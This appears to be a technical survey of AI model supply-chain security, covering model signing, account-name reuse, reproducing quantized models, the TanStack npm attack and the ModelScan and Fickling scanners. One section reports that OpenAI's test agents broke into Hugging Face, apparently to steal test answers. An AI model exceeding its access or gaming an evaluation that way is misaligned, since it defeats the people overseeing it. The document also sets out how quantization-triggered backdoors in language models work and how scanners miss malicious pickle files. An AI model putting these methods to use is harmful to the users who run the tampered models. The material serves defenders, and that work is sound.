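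This approach should lead to many more signed models because uploaders don't have to do anything, but it also makes the registry responsible for confirming the signer's identity. CoSAI's claim that signing has "completely eliminated" the risk of a compromised registry altering a model holds only if the attacker can't obtain a signature in the publisher's name. Someone who took over Kaggle's login system might be able to obtain one for any account.

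Other large distributors have been slower. In December 2025 ralphbean noted that Hugging Face had no feature for signing models with OMS, though the project planned to persuade the company to add one. Publishers can still upload a signature as an ordinary file for users to check. In July 2026 Maruseac named Ollama, a popular program for downloading and running models on personal computers, among the tools that still needed support for signatures. He also hoped that libraries such as PyTorch would one day verify a model before loading it and stop if the check failed, which would protect users who never check models themselves.

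### What users could check after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). The company had also checked its container images and software packages and found them clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, more detailed report from the company, which says that the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets that seemed to relate to the test, and that no other public models or datasets were affected.

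Hugging Face's first statement made a stronger claim about its own software, which it had "verified clean", than about the models, where it had found no evidence of tampering. The company builds its own software and can compare it with its own records. Most of the models come from outside, and without a publisher's signature, the company must rely on its own systems to determine what the original files looked like.

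Users had the same difficulty. If the publisher had provided an OMS signature, users who knew the publisher's identity or key from another source could run the tool again to check whether the files still matched. Anyone who had kept a copy from before 9 July, when the attack began, could compare it with a new download. *model transparency*, a copy of the tool's instructions, describes a command that simplifies this comparison by computing a single digest for a whole folder. People who first downloaded an unsigned model after the break-in had to trust the company's account or find a digest someone else had recorded earlier.

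Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which programs use in place of a password. A thief with a publisher's token could upload altered files under that publisher's name. If the publisher signed with a separate key or login, the thief could not sign the new files, and anyone who checked the signatures would notice. Signing would protect less if the registry itself confirmed signers' identities, as in Kaggle's prototype, because the stolen token might then be enough to get a valid signature.

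### Account names that change hands

Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Saraf and Balassiano of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, showed that this is unsafe because anyone could register the name of a deleted account. An attacker who does so can upload a malicious model under the original path, and every program that still uses the path will download it.

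The danger is harder to see when a publisher has moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old path to the new one, so programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update the name. Once an attacker registers the old account and recreates the model's path, the redirect stops and the same programs receive the attacker's model, with no failure in between.

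Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each service they found models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access to the machine running it. The attack worked on both services, and they then removed their code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names that could be reused, and several vulnerable models in Kaggle's catalogue. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared and blocking their deployment. In September the researchers wrote that the wider risk remained.

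Checking the publisher's identity would have exposed the replacement if the original publisher had signed the model and the program had required that signature. The attacker could register the account name but could not log in as the original signer, and a copy of the old signature would not match the malicious files. The check would still pass if a publisher transferred a model to a new account without changing its files, because the old signature would remain valid.

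The result depends on which identity the program checks. If the certificate contained only the registry account's name, a new owner of that name could obtain a matching certificate. To prevent this, a registry that confirms identities would have to use a permanent account number or never reissue a name. Email addresses can have the same weakness, since someone who buys a defunct company's domain can receive mail at its old addresses and perhaps log in with them.

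For unsigned models, Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting one exact version by its commit hash, which Git computes from the files and their history. An attacker's new repository would not contain that commit, so the download would fail. They also suggest keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage. Neither method requires the publisher to do anything, but the user has to review and approve every update. With a signature, a program could accept new versions automatically if they came from the same publisher.

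## Quantized models: the signed file is not the file people run

Developers usually sign a model's weights at full precision, with 16 bits for each number. At that precision, a model with 7 billion parameters is about 14 GB, which is too much for many laptops, so many users instead download a quantized copy that stores most weights in about 4 bits and needs roughly a third of the space. The copy is a different file with a different digest, so the developer's signature does not cover it.

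Some developers convert their own models. IBM's *gguf* repository, for example, automatically converts the company's Granite models to the GGUF format. But users of popular models often choose among copies from several publishers. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that at least two independent publishers offered copies of 61 of the 100 most popular language models. It also compared different publishers' copies of the same model in the same quantization format. In 98.1% of these groups, the publishers had no identical files. A user therefore usually can't check one publisher's copy by comparing its digest with another's.

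*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines whether users could check a copy by recreating it from the source weights.

### What goes into a conversion

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code, and stores a scale for each block of weights. Multiplying the code by the scale gives back roughly the original weight. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 gets the code 3, which converts back to 0.3. For the most popular GGUF formats, the open-source program llama.cpp tries several scales for each block and keeps the one that gives the smallest overall error.

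The finished file depends on five inputs:

| Input | Effect on the file |
|---|---|
| Source weights | Supply the numbers to round |
| Recipe | Sets the number format for each tensor, one of the arrays that make up the weights |
| Calibration data | Shows which weights matter most, so that the program can round those more accurately |
| Build environment | Affects the arithmetic, through the version of llama.cpp, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor |
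| Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | Go into the same file as the weights |

llama.cpp takes the calibration data in the form of an importance matrix. To make one, the converter runs the model on sample text and records statistics about how the model uses each weight. Some publishers skip this step.

### Why the converter's signature is not enough

Suppose Carol converts Alice's model to GGUF and signs the result with OMS. Bob can tell from her signature who made the file, but not whether she converted Alice's weights faithfully. Her signature would be just as valid if she had inserted a backdoor during the conversion.

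Carol would not even need to change the weights much. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack in which a dishonest converter plants a backdoor by choosing whether to round selected weights up or down. In *LLMQuA* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor attack during the quantization of language models and called for integrity checks when companies deploy them.

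Bob could detect such tampering by repeating the conversion. If he gets a file with the same digest from the same inputs, Carol's file is the one those inputs produce. Software developers call this approach reproducible builds. According to Liu and Tsai, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, are identical when rebuilt under different conditions.

Most obstacles to reproducing ordinary software are trivial, such as a date or a folder name left in the finished file. Debian's *Bug#1113813* (2025) reports that the llama.cpp package was not reproducible because a manual page recorded how many processors the build machine had. Developers can remove such details without affecting the program. Quantized models are harder to reproduce because the build environment can change the weights.

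### What publishers disclose

Liu and Tsai started with the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. For each repository, they examined the metadata at the start of one representative file and searched the model card, the page that describes the model. To pass, a repository had to make the source weights and any importance matrix available and record the llama.cpp version and build environment.

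None of the 198 repositories passed. The source weights and any importance matrix were available for 148, but this is an upper bound because it counts weights in the stated base model's repository, which may predate the fine-tuning if the model was fine-tuned. Only 111 repositories met the requirement with their own full-precision GGUF file. Nineteen model cards gave the llama.cpp version, and none named the compiler or the type of processor used for the conversion.

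The result of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure, not whether the files can be reproduced. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could have passed that part of the check on its metadata alone. Someone who guesses the environment correctly can still get an exact match. For 44 of the 198 files, the researchers had not established that the environment affects the output.

### Recomputing eight files

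The researchers then tried to recompute a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four of these repositories, all by bartowski. This publisher discloses more than most, including full-precision GGUF files, importance matrices and the llama.cpp version. The researchers compared the digests of individual tensors and left out the metadata, because llama.cpp records in it where the importance matrix was stored on the converter's computer.

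Only one of the eight files matched completely when the researchers used just the information on the model card. The table shows how the results changed once they supplied two missing settings. Intel and AMD make x86 processors, and recent Macs use ARM processors.

| File | Matching tensors from the card alone, on x86 | With both settings, on x86 | With both settings, on ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
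| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | Not all | Not all |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | All but one |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | All but one |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | All | All | All |

On x86, 7 of the 8 files matched, and on ARM, 5 did. One missing setting was the exact recipe, meaning the format used for each tensor. The model card lists only "Q4_K_M", a standard 4-bit preset, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. Users can copy the recipe from the finished file, which lists every tensor's format. When the researchers recomputed all 23 quantized versions of the smallest model on x86, every one matched with the recipe and none matched with the preset alone. The other missing setting controls how the compiler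 handles certain arithmetic, and on x86 the default was already correct for the newer models.

The 4-bit file of the 7-billion-parameter model was made with an older version of llama.cpp that adapts its code to the compiling machine's processor. The researchers tried six builds without finding the publisher's environment. The two partial failures on ARM were harmless because blocks containing only zeros had received different codes for the same value, but a digest check would still reject those files.

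The trial used the publisher's own importance matrix. When Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, but quantizing the model with the new matrix changed 141 of its 335 tensors. Publishers who want others to check their files therefore have to release the matrix.

### One rounding step

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and usually round after each calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. Many processors can also multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds only at the end, which gives 0.0088.

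Both methods are valid, and the compiler determines which one a program uses. Combining the two operations is called floating-point contraction. In llama.cpp, the small difference can change which scale is selected as best for a block, and a different scale can change the codes of that block's weights.

Liu and Tsai tested this by quantizing one model into four formats on an x86 machine and an ARM machine. Each machine gave the same result every time, but their results differed for three of the formats. The compiler on the ARM machine used contraction by default, while the x86 build did not. After the researchers turned contraction off with the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off`, all four formats matched. 3GPP's *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"* describes the same problem and fix in codec software, after Apple's compiler began using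 contraction by default.

The option has almost no effect on quality. The researchers tested one model with 1.5 billion parameters in one 4-bit format. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06% increase was too small to distinguish from measurement error. The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for reproducible quantization, had already traced the problem to contraction and proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp turn contraction off by default. The proposal was still open in September.

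### When an exact match is not possible

If Bob doesn't know the build environment, his copy may differ from Carol's even if she was honest. He could then check whether the differences look accidental. In a 4-bit copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, contraction changed 0.22% of the weights, most of them very slightly. Changing a weight's code by one step typically moved the weight about 20 times as far, so a statistical test could detect random tampering once there was enough of it.

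The more build environments Bob has to allow for, the more tampering he might miss. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could make about 2 million random one-step changes to this model without exceeding the differences they saw between honest builds.

An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far fewer of them. The researchers altered only the weights that represent a single word, keeping every change below the test's threshold. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. They base their proposal on an exact comparison because it would catch even one altered weight.

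### A signed manifest for conversions

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest of everything that went into the file. Carol's manifest would contain the digests of the source weights and importance matrix, along with the recipe, build environment, tokenizer, template and metadata. By signing it, she would be making a claim about how she made the file, which she doesn't do with an OMS signature.

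Independent parties would repeat the conversion and publish signed reports in a transparency log stating whether their results matched. Bob could read the reports without repeating the conversion himself. If everyone who uses the recorded inputs gets the same file, one honest report is enough to expose a false claim. Most of the technology already exists, and ggufpacker can produce signed statements of this kind for files it packs.

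Checking only a random sample of the file would save little. If an attacker altered 100 of the roughly 27 million blocks in a model with 7 billion parameters, a verifier would have to check about 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. The verifier would generally still need to download all the source weights to confirm that they were genuine.

A manifest shows which inputs Carol used, but somebody still has to judge whether they are safe. She could choose harmful calibration data and record it accurately. If she also converted Alice's original files into the full-precision GGUF file that quantization starts from, Bob would have to repeat that conversion too to connect the copy to the weights Alice signed. The researchers repeated the conversion for one repository and got an exact match.

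A matching digest also doesn't mean that the model works well. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 327 GGUF files and found official releases that were defective without any visible warning. If a defect comes from the recorded inputs, everyone who repeats the conversion will reproduce it.

### Source weights that turn harmful when quantized

An attacker can also prepare the source weights so that an honest conversion makes the model harmful. This works because many weights round to the same code. With a scale of 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both get the code 3. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that testing a full-precision model therefore doesn't guarantee how its quantized copy will behave.

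*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such attack to work on the widely used GGUF formats that search for the best scale. The researchers trained a model to behave harmfully, then retrained it to behave well at full precision while limiting how far each weight could move. Most weights still rounded to the same codes, so the harmful behaviour returned when somebody quantized the model, even if the attacker did not control the conversion.

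In one experiment, a modified version of Llama 3.1 8B produced code without detectable security flaws 99.9% of the time at full precision, compared with 71.5% for the original model. After ordinary 4-bit quantization, the modified model's rate fell to 20%. Its score on a general knowledge test dropped by only about one point, so a user checking that score would have had little reason for suspicion. In another experiment, the quantized model mentioned McDonald's in 87% of its answers, compared with fewer than 1% for the full-precision model.

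Signatures and recomputation can't detect this attack. The publisher's signature on the source weights is genuine, Carol converts them honestly, and anyone who repeats the conversion gets the same harmful file. *Widening the Gap* extends the attack to several more advanced quantization methods, including GPTQ, AWQ and another family of GGUF formats.

Users can reduce the risk by testing the quantized copy they plan to run, although a test may miss behaviour nobody thought to look for. Egashira and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization could restore the original level of code security. The right amount of noise differs between models, and too much makes the model perform worse.

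In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) found that noise reduced the success rate of the attack in *Widening the Gap* only from 68% to 59%. Their own method, which adds a correction to the quantized model, reduced the rate to 0.3% but increased the average size of their test models from 2.8 to 4.9 GiB. A smaller correction added about 3% to the size and left a success rate of 7%. They tested three quantization formats, none of them GGUF.

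Defences that change the weights or their rounding also change the file's digest. If Carol used one, her manifest would have to record it precisely, including any random noise, so others could still reproduce her copy.

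## The TanStack attack of May 2026: malware with valid Sigstore signatures

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, all with valid Sigstore attestations. The packages belong to TanStack, an open-source project that makes tools for building websites. The security company Snyk reports in *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) that one of the packages has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. Snyk describes the attack as the first documented case of a malicious npm package with valid signed provenance. The packages were ordinary software rather than models, but npm uses the same Sigstore services as model publishers.

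### How the attacker reached the release system

TanStack releases its packages through GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's workflows on GitHub's machines. GitHub gives the release workflow a short-lived login token, and npm accepts new versions from anyone who presents a token issued to that workflow. This method, which npm calls trusted publishing, removes the need for a stored npm password. The same kind of token can be used to get a signing certificate from Fulcio.

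TanStack's own *Postmortem*, in the copy hosted by traeai, explains that the attacker combined three weaknesses, none of which would have been enough alone:

1. **Untrusted code ran in a trusted workflow.** Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built certain proposals to measure their effect on package size, and it ran inside the project's own environment. The attacker submitted a proposal that contained malicious code, and the workflow ran it.
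2. **The code poisoned a shared cache.** Workflows save downloaded packages in a cache so that they don't have to fetch them again. The measuring workflow shared its cache with the release workflow, so the attacker could leave malicious files for the release workflow to load. TanStack had tried to restrict the measuring workflow to read-only access, but the restriction did not cover the cache.
3. **Malware took the signing identity.** Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. It loaded the poisoned cache, and the malware took the workflow's login token.

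The malware used the token to publish directly to npm. TanStack's tests had failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but npm accepted the packages because the token was genuine. A second release run started soon afterwards and loaded the same cache, and the malware published another version of each package. GitHub recorded both runs as failures.

The short life of keyless credentials did not help, because the malware was already running when GitHub issued the token.

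### How the worm spread

The malicious packages stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed them, then used these credentials to publish infected versions of other packages the victims maintained. Security researchers call this worm Mini Shai-Hulud. By the end of the day, Snyk had documented at least 170 affected packages.

The infected packages included software that developers use to connect their programs to Mistral AI's models. In its security advisory, Mistral (2026) traces the infection to a developer's device and reports no impact on its wider infrastructure. The infected npm packages did not work because they referred to a missing file, but a version on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, stole credentials from Linux computers as soon as a program imported it. Each set of packages stayed online for a few hours. The software company Grafana Labs faced a ransom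 demand after the attack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the intruders reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

### What the attestations stated

Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, reproduces the attestation from one of the malicious packages. It contained these statements:

| Field | Value | Why it was true |
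|---|---|---|
| Repository | TanStack/router | The workflow belonged to this project |
| Workflow | The project's release script | A maintainer's merge had started this script |
| Branch | `main` | The maintainer had merged the fix into this branch |
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub | The malware ran on this machine |
| Run | The number of a run on 11 May | The run took place, though it ended in failure |

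Nobody had forged or altered any of this, but the attestation did not state that the tests had passed, that the package came from the workflow's publishing step or that its contents matched the source code. Users who saw the right project, script and branch could easily assume all three.

### The SLSA levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is an industry framework for judging how well a software producer protects its work from tampering. Its build levels describe how far a user can trust a provenance attestation. SLSA's *Build* defines them as follows:

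| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Catches mistakes, but an attacker can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also keeps runs from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Prevents tampering during the build |

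A package's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. SLSA also does not cover whether the source code is secure or its producer is honest.

### Level 2 or Level 3?

Kurmi and Snyk both reported that the malicious packages had valid Level 3 attestations, which would mean the attack defeated the strongest protection SLSA offers for builds. The SLSA project replied in its analysis of the attack that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

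The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the published requirements support its position. Level 3 forbids one run from putting false entries in a cache that another run uses, and build steps from reaching signing secrets. The attacker did both, so the release system cannot have met Level 3. The attestations were valid, but the reports misstated their level.

The mistake is easy to make because the attestation Kurmi reproduces includes the builder's name but not a level. Users have to find out separately how well that builder isolates its runs. Projects can reach Level 3 on GitHub by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but they then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

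### What each remedy would have caught

The malicious packages came from the right workflow on the right branch, so they would have passed the usual check that an attestation names the expected repository and workflow. Snyk's recommendation to restrict publishing to one workflow and one branch would not have helped either. Such checks are still useful against an impostor who publishes from another project.

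An isolated builder would have blocked the attack at the cache. In June 2026, GitHub moved closer to this by stopping less trusted workflows from changing the cache that other workflows use. It also changed its standard tool for fetching code, which now refuses by default to fetch outsiders' code in the kinds of workflow that attackers most often exploit. TanStack removed the risky trigger and switched off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

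Version 1.2 of SLSA adds source attestations, which record how a change entered a project, including who was involved and whether required reviews took place. They can expose an attacker who slips code into the repository. At TanStack, however, the attacker withdrew the malicious proposal, and nobody merged it. The release started from a maintainer's genuine fix, so a source attestation for that fix would probably have looked normal.

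An alert could have warned TanStack when packages appeared on npm during a failed run. The SLSA project estimates that this would have revealed the attack within minutes and could have shortened users' exposure by hours. The estimate of hours looks optimistic, because an outside researcher publicly reported the packages about half an hour after the first ones appeared, and much of the later delay came from removing them. npm does not let a project withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff to do it. The alert would also have depended on luck, since the runs failed only after the malware broke the tests. TanStack acknowledges in its postmortem that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

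Independent rebuilds would have worked better against this attack. Another organisation would have built the packages from the same source code on its own machines, without TanStack's cache, and got clean copies. Users could have installed those copies or compared them with the ones on npm. The comparison requires a reproducible build, as it does for quantized models, and protects only people who wait for the result before installing.

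Inspecting the packages themselves did expose the malware. Snyk reports that automated analysis flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication. Kurmi compared a clean version of one package with an infected one and found the download had grown from 190 KB to 905 KB, partly because of a large file the normal build would have left out.

A person could also approve each release, an option npm introduced in May 2026 as staged publishing. The automated system uploads a new version, but npm does not release it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that a project can also configure npm to reject direct publishing from its workflow. With that setting, the stolen token could only have queued the malicious versions for approval. A maintainer might still have approved them by mistake,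 though two unexpected releases of 42 packages from failed runs should have looked suspicious.

Other changes make it harder for a worm to spread. Kurmi found that the TanStack worm searched for npm tokens that allow publishing without two-factor authentication. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) says that around January 2027, such tokens will lose the ability to publish directly. GitHub's automatic update service now waits three days before proposing a routine update, which gives researchers time to find malware.

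### The Red Hat attack three weeks later

On 1 June 2026, an attacker published infected versions of npm packages belonging to Red Hat. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (Red Hat, 2026) confirms that someone used a compromised GitHub account to push unauthorised commits to the company's repositories. The SANS Internet Storm Center counted at least 32 affected packages and reported that they too had valid SLSA provenance.

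*Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (BoostSecurity, 2026) reports that the attacker created temporary branches, some lasting about a second, and added a counterfeit workflow with the same filename as Red Hat's real release workflow. The attacker did not have to interfere with the real workflow because npm checks the repository and the workflow's filename, but not its contents or branch. A project can restrict the branch through a separate GitHub setting, which BoostSecurity infers Red Hat had not used.

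The attestations named the temporary branches, so a user who checked them and accepted only packages from `main` would have rejected the malicious packages. BoostSecurity adds that staged publishing would have stopped the automated release.

### A model signed at the end of a training pipeline

Neither attack is known to have altered a model, but the way signing works suggests that an automated training pipeline could have the same weakness. Suppose Alice's company trains a model and signs it with OMS in the pipeline's last step. Before training, the pipeline installs dozens of Python libraries and loads a base model and some cached data. If one of the libraries is malicious, it could change the weights or add a file before signing. The signed list would then include the changed weights or the added file, so Bob's check would pass.

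The library could also steal the pipeline's login token and sign a different model in Alice's name. She could prevent this by separating signing from training. The training job would have no permission to request a login token and would only pass the finished files to a signing job. The signing job would install as little software as possible and share no cache with other jobs.

This separation would not stop the library from altering the model during training. Level 3 would not necessarily stop it either, because the pipeline installs the library as a normal input. Alice would have to check the libraries and install only the exact versions she had approved. A system like the Atlas prototype, which records the digest of everything that enters each step, could help her find the malicious library later.

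Some remedies for ordinary software would work less well for a model. Few outsiders could check a model by rebuilding it, because repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original and small differences in arithmetic usually lead to different weights. A person approving a release could confirm that the run succeeded and that the folder contains only the expected files, but could not see whether someone had altered the weights.

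If Alice signs with a Sigstore login, her monitoring program could at least compare the entries in Rekor with her list of successful runs. A signature without a matching run would be a reason to withdraw the model and investigate. A company that signs with its own private key and no public log would need a separate record of each use of the key, stored where the training pipeline cannot change it.

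## ModelScan: finding dangerous instructions in a model file without loading it

The signatures in the TanStack attack were valid, and researchers found the malware by inspecting the packages. ModelScan, an open-source program, similarly inspects model files for instructions that could run code or access files, without loading the model. The security company Protect AI created it, drawing on an earlier scanner called picklescan, which Hugging Face uses.

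The security company Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in July 2025, according to Cankurt's *Protect AI Guardian*. It now sells Guardian, a commercial scanner built on ModelScan, as part of Prisma AIRS. ModelScan is still free on PyPI, where the latest version is 0.8.8, and is still listed there as a Protect AI project (Protect AI, *ModelScan*).

### How ModelScan reads a pickle file

Suppose Bob has downloaded a PyTorch model and wants to check it before opening it. ModelScan goes through these steps:

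1. It identifies the format, mainly from the file's extension. Most PyTorch files are ZIP archives, so it looks inside the archive for the pickle data.
2. It reads the data as bytes and separates them into pickle instructions. It does not carry out the instructions, so any malicious code stays inactive.
3. It lists the functions that the instructions would fetch.
4. It compares each function with a blocklist, a list of what is forbidden.
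5. It gives each match a severity: critical, high, medium or low.
6. It reports the matches, on the screen or in a file that other programs can read.

The third step is easy when a file uses the GLOBAL instruction, which contains the names of the module and the function. Newer pickle files often put the two names on the stack as text and then use the STACK_GLOBAL instruction to fetch the function. The scanner then has to work out which pieces of text STACK_GLOBAL would take. A pickle file can also refer to a function by a number that Python looks up in a table. Qin and colleagues made two malicious test files that used such numbers, and ModelScan scanned both and reported no problems.

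Protect AI compares the scan to reading the file as a string, and most scans take only seconds. But a simple text search would raise many false alarms. A pickle file might harmlessly contain the word "system" because it is in a language model's vocabulary. ModelScan has to distinguish such data from an instruction to fetch the function `system`.

The scanner bases severity on the function called, so a call to `system` that prints a greeting gets the same rating as one that deletes every file. DefectDojo's *ModelScan*, a guide to importing the scanner's reports into a program for tracking security problems, notes that the findings have no vulnerability numbers. Each finding names a module and an operation, but Bob still has to find out why the model needs that operation.

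### A clean model and a dangerous one

Here is a simplified example with two PyTorch files. The second is a copy of the first to which an attacker has added a call to the operating system.

| File | Functions the pickle would fetch | Match on the blocklist | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | `collections.OrderedDict`, `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` | None | No issues found |
| Altered model | The same two, and `posix.system` | `posix.system` | Critical |

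The clean model needs `OrderedDict` to keep its named parts in order and `_rebuild_tensor_v2` to turn the stored numbers back into arrays. `posix.system` passes a command to the operating system, which isn't needed to load a model. Programmers normally write this function as `os.system`, but Python records it under the module `posix` on Linux and macOS, and under `nt` on Windows. A blocklist therefore needs an entry for each of the three names.

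McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, ran a similar test for the SANS Internet Storm Center on a model that classifies text as positive or negative. ModelScan found no issues in the original. McRee then added a command to display the Google Cloud credentials stored on the computer. When loaded, the altered model displayed the credentials and still classified text as usual. ModelScan flagged the altered model's call to `system` as critical.

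### Keras and TensorFlow files

ModelScan also reads files made with Keras, a library for building neural networks. A Keras file describes the model as a series of layers. Most layers are standard types whose code is already in the library, but a Lambda layer contains a Python function written by the model's author. The function might just divide the brightness of each pixel by 255, but it could also steal a password. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-KERAS-101* warns that the code runs when the model loads, before anyone uses it.

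ModelScan finds this code by checking the description of the layers for Lambda layers, in both the older H5 format and the newer `.keras` format. A match means that the file contains custom code, which may or may not be malicious. Palo Alto Networks' commercial service makes a finer distinction. In its results for the company's demonstration repository, *ScanMe / Models*, it labels a Lambda layer "suspicious" if the layer can run code and "unsafe" if the service has detected an attack in it.

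TensorFlow, another library for building models, has a format called SavedModel, which stores the model's calculations as a graph of operations. Most operations do arithmetic, such as multiplying two arrays, but `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` access the user's disk. For this reason, Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TF-301* advises users to treat a SavedModel as packaged code. ModelScan lists the operations in the graph and reports the dangerous ones. Protect AI gives the example of a model that used `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` to copy a user's Amazon cloud credentials to another location.

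Unlike a pickle attack, which runs when the file is loaded, `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` run when the model processes an input. A user who loaded such a model in an isolated test environment and watched for suspicious activity would therefore see nothing until the model ran. A static scan can find the operations beforehand because they are already in the graph.

ModelScan's basic package includes the pickle scanner, but users have to install optional components for full support of H5 and TensorFlow files.

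### Files that ModelScan does not read

Protect AI lists pickle and its variants, Keras and SavedModel as the formats ModelScan supports. DefectDojo also mentions files from NumPy, a library for numerical arrays. Neither list includes GGUF, ONNX or safetensors. The omission of safetensors matters least, because that format has no way to call functions. GGUF files do not contain pickle instructions, but they can carry a chat template, which ModelScan does not examine. ModelScan is also not designed to inspect ordinary Python files that come with a model, such as the one that installed malware from the fake OpenAI repository in May 2026.

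Some commercial products read more formats. JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* lists GGUF as a supported format, and Cankurt reports that Guardian handles more than 35 formats, including ONNX and safetensors. But a scanner may support a format without checking everything in it, so a user worried about chat templates needs to know whether the scanner reads them.

ModelScan reports the outcome to other programs as a number, called an exit code:

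| Exit code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The scan finished and found nothing |
| 1 | The scan finished and found something dangerous |
| 2 | The scan failed |
| 3 | ModelScan received no files it supports |
| 4 | The user gave invalid or incomplete options |

Codes 0 and 3 are easy to confuse because neither comes with a warning about the model. Docs.rs' *securegit 0.8.5* shows the source code of a tool that runs ModelScan and treats code 3 as an empty list of findings. If a user gave this tool a folder containing only GGUF files, it would report no problems, just as it would for a clean pickle file. ModelScan can also return code 0 without examining every file. It skips files it cannot read, so a folder with one clean pickle file and one GGUF file could produce that code. The option `--show-skipped` lists the skipped files, and a company that relies on ModelScan should check the list.

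ModelScan can also fail on formats it is meant to support. Qin and colleagues collected 685 pickle-based files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, and ModelScan scanned only 69.5% of them. These files were probably harder to scan than most, but the result shows why a failed scan should count as a reason to investigate.

### Fickling: decoding the program

Fickling, made by the security company Trail of Bits, also reads pickle files without running them, but it produces much more detail. It has its own version of Python's pickle machine, which follows each instruction and tracks the stack. When it reaches a function call, it writes the call as a line of Python instead of running it. Security researchers call this symbolic execution.

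For the earlier file that prints "hello", ModelScan would extract the name `builtins.print` and check it against the blocklist. Fickling would also work out that the file calls this function with the text `hello`, and would show the call as ordinary code. In a demonstration by the security training company 8kSec, a simple scanner counts one dangerous function in a malicious PyTorch file, while Fickling shows the exact command that the file would pass to `posix.system`.

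Fickling can also look for other clues in the decoded program. *Fickling*, PyPI's page for version 0.1.13, gives an example in which a file calls `eval`, a function that runs Python code supplied as text. Fickling labels the file "overtly malicious" both because it calls `eval` and because it never uses the result. A legitimate model file calls functions to build the model's parts, so it normally uses what they return. An attacker may want only the side effect, such as a stolen file. An unused result is not a decisive clue, since in 8kSec's example the result of the malicious call becomes the loaded object.

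Qin and colleagues point out that this extra detail can be too much in a large model, where the few lines that matter may be hard to find among those that rebuild the weights. They criticise ModelScan and picklescan for giving too little detail, because a warning that a file fetches `getattr` doesn't show how the file uses it.

A clean result from this kind of analysis does not prove that a file is safe. In *Never a dill moment* (2021), Trail of Bits ran Fickling's safety check on a file that contained only a short list. Fickling reported no overtly unsafe code but warned that the file might still be unsafe.

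### Fickling's allowlist

Fickling later gained a second kind of check, designed for AI models, that uses an allowlist (a list of permitted functions). Once a developer adds one line at the start of a program, Fickling checks every function that a pickle file would import. If a function is not on the list, loading stops with an error.

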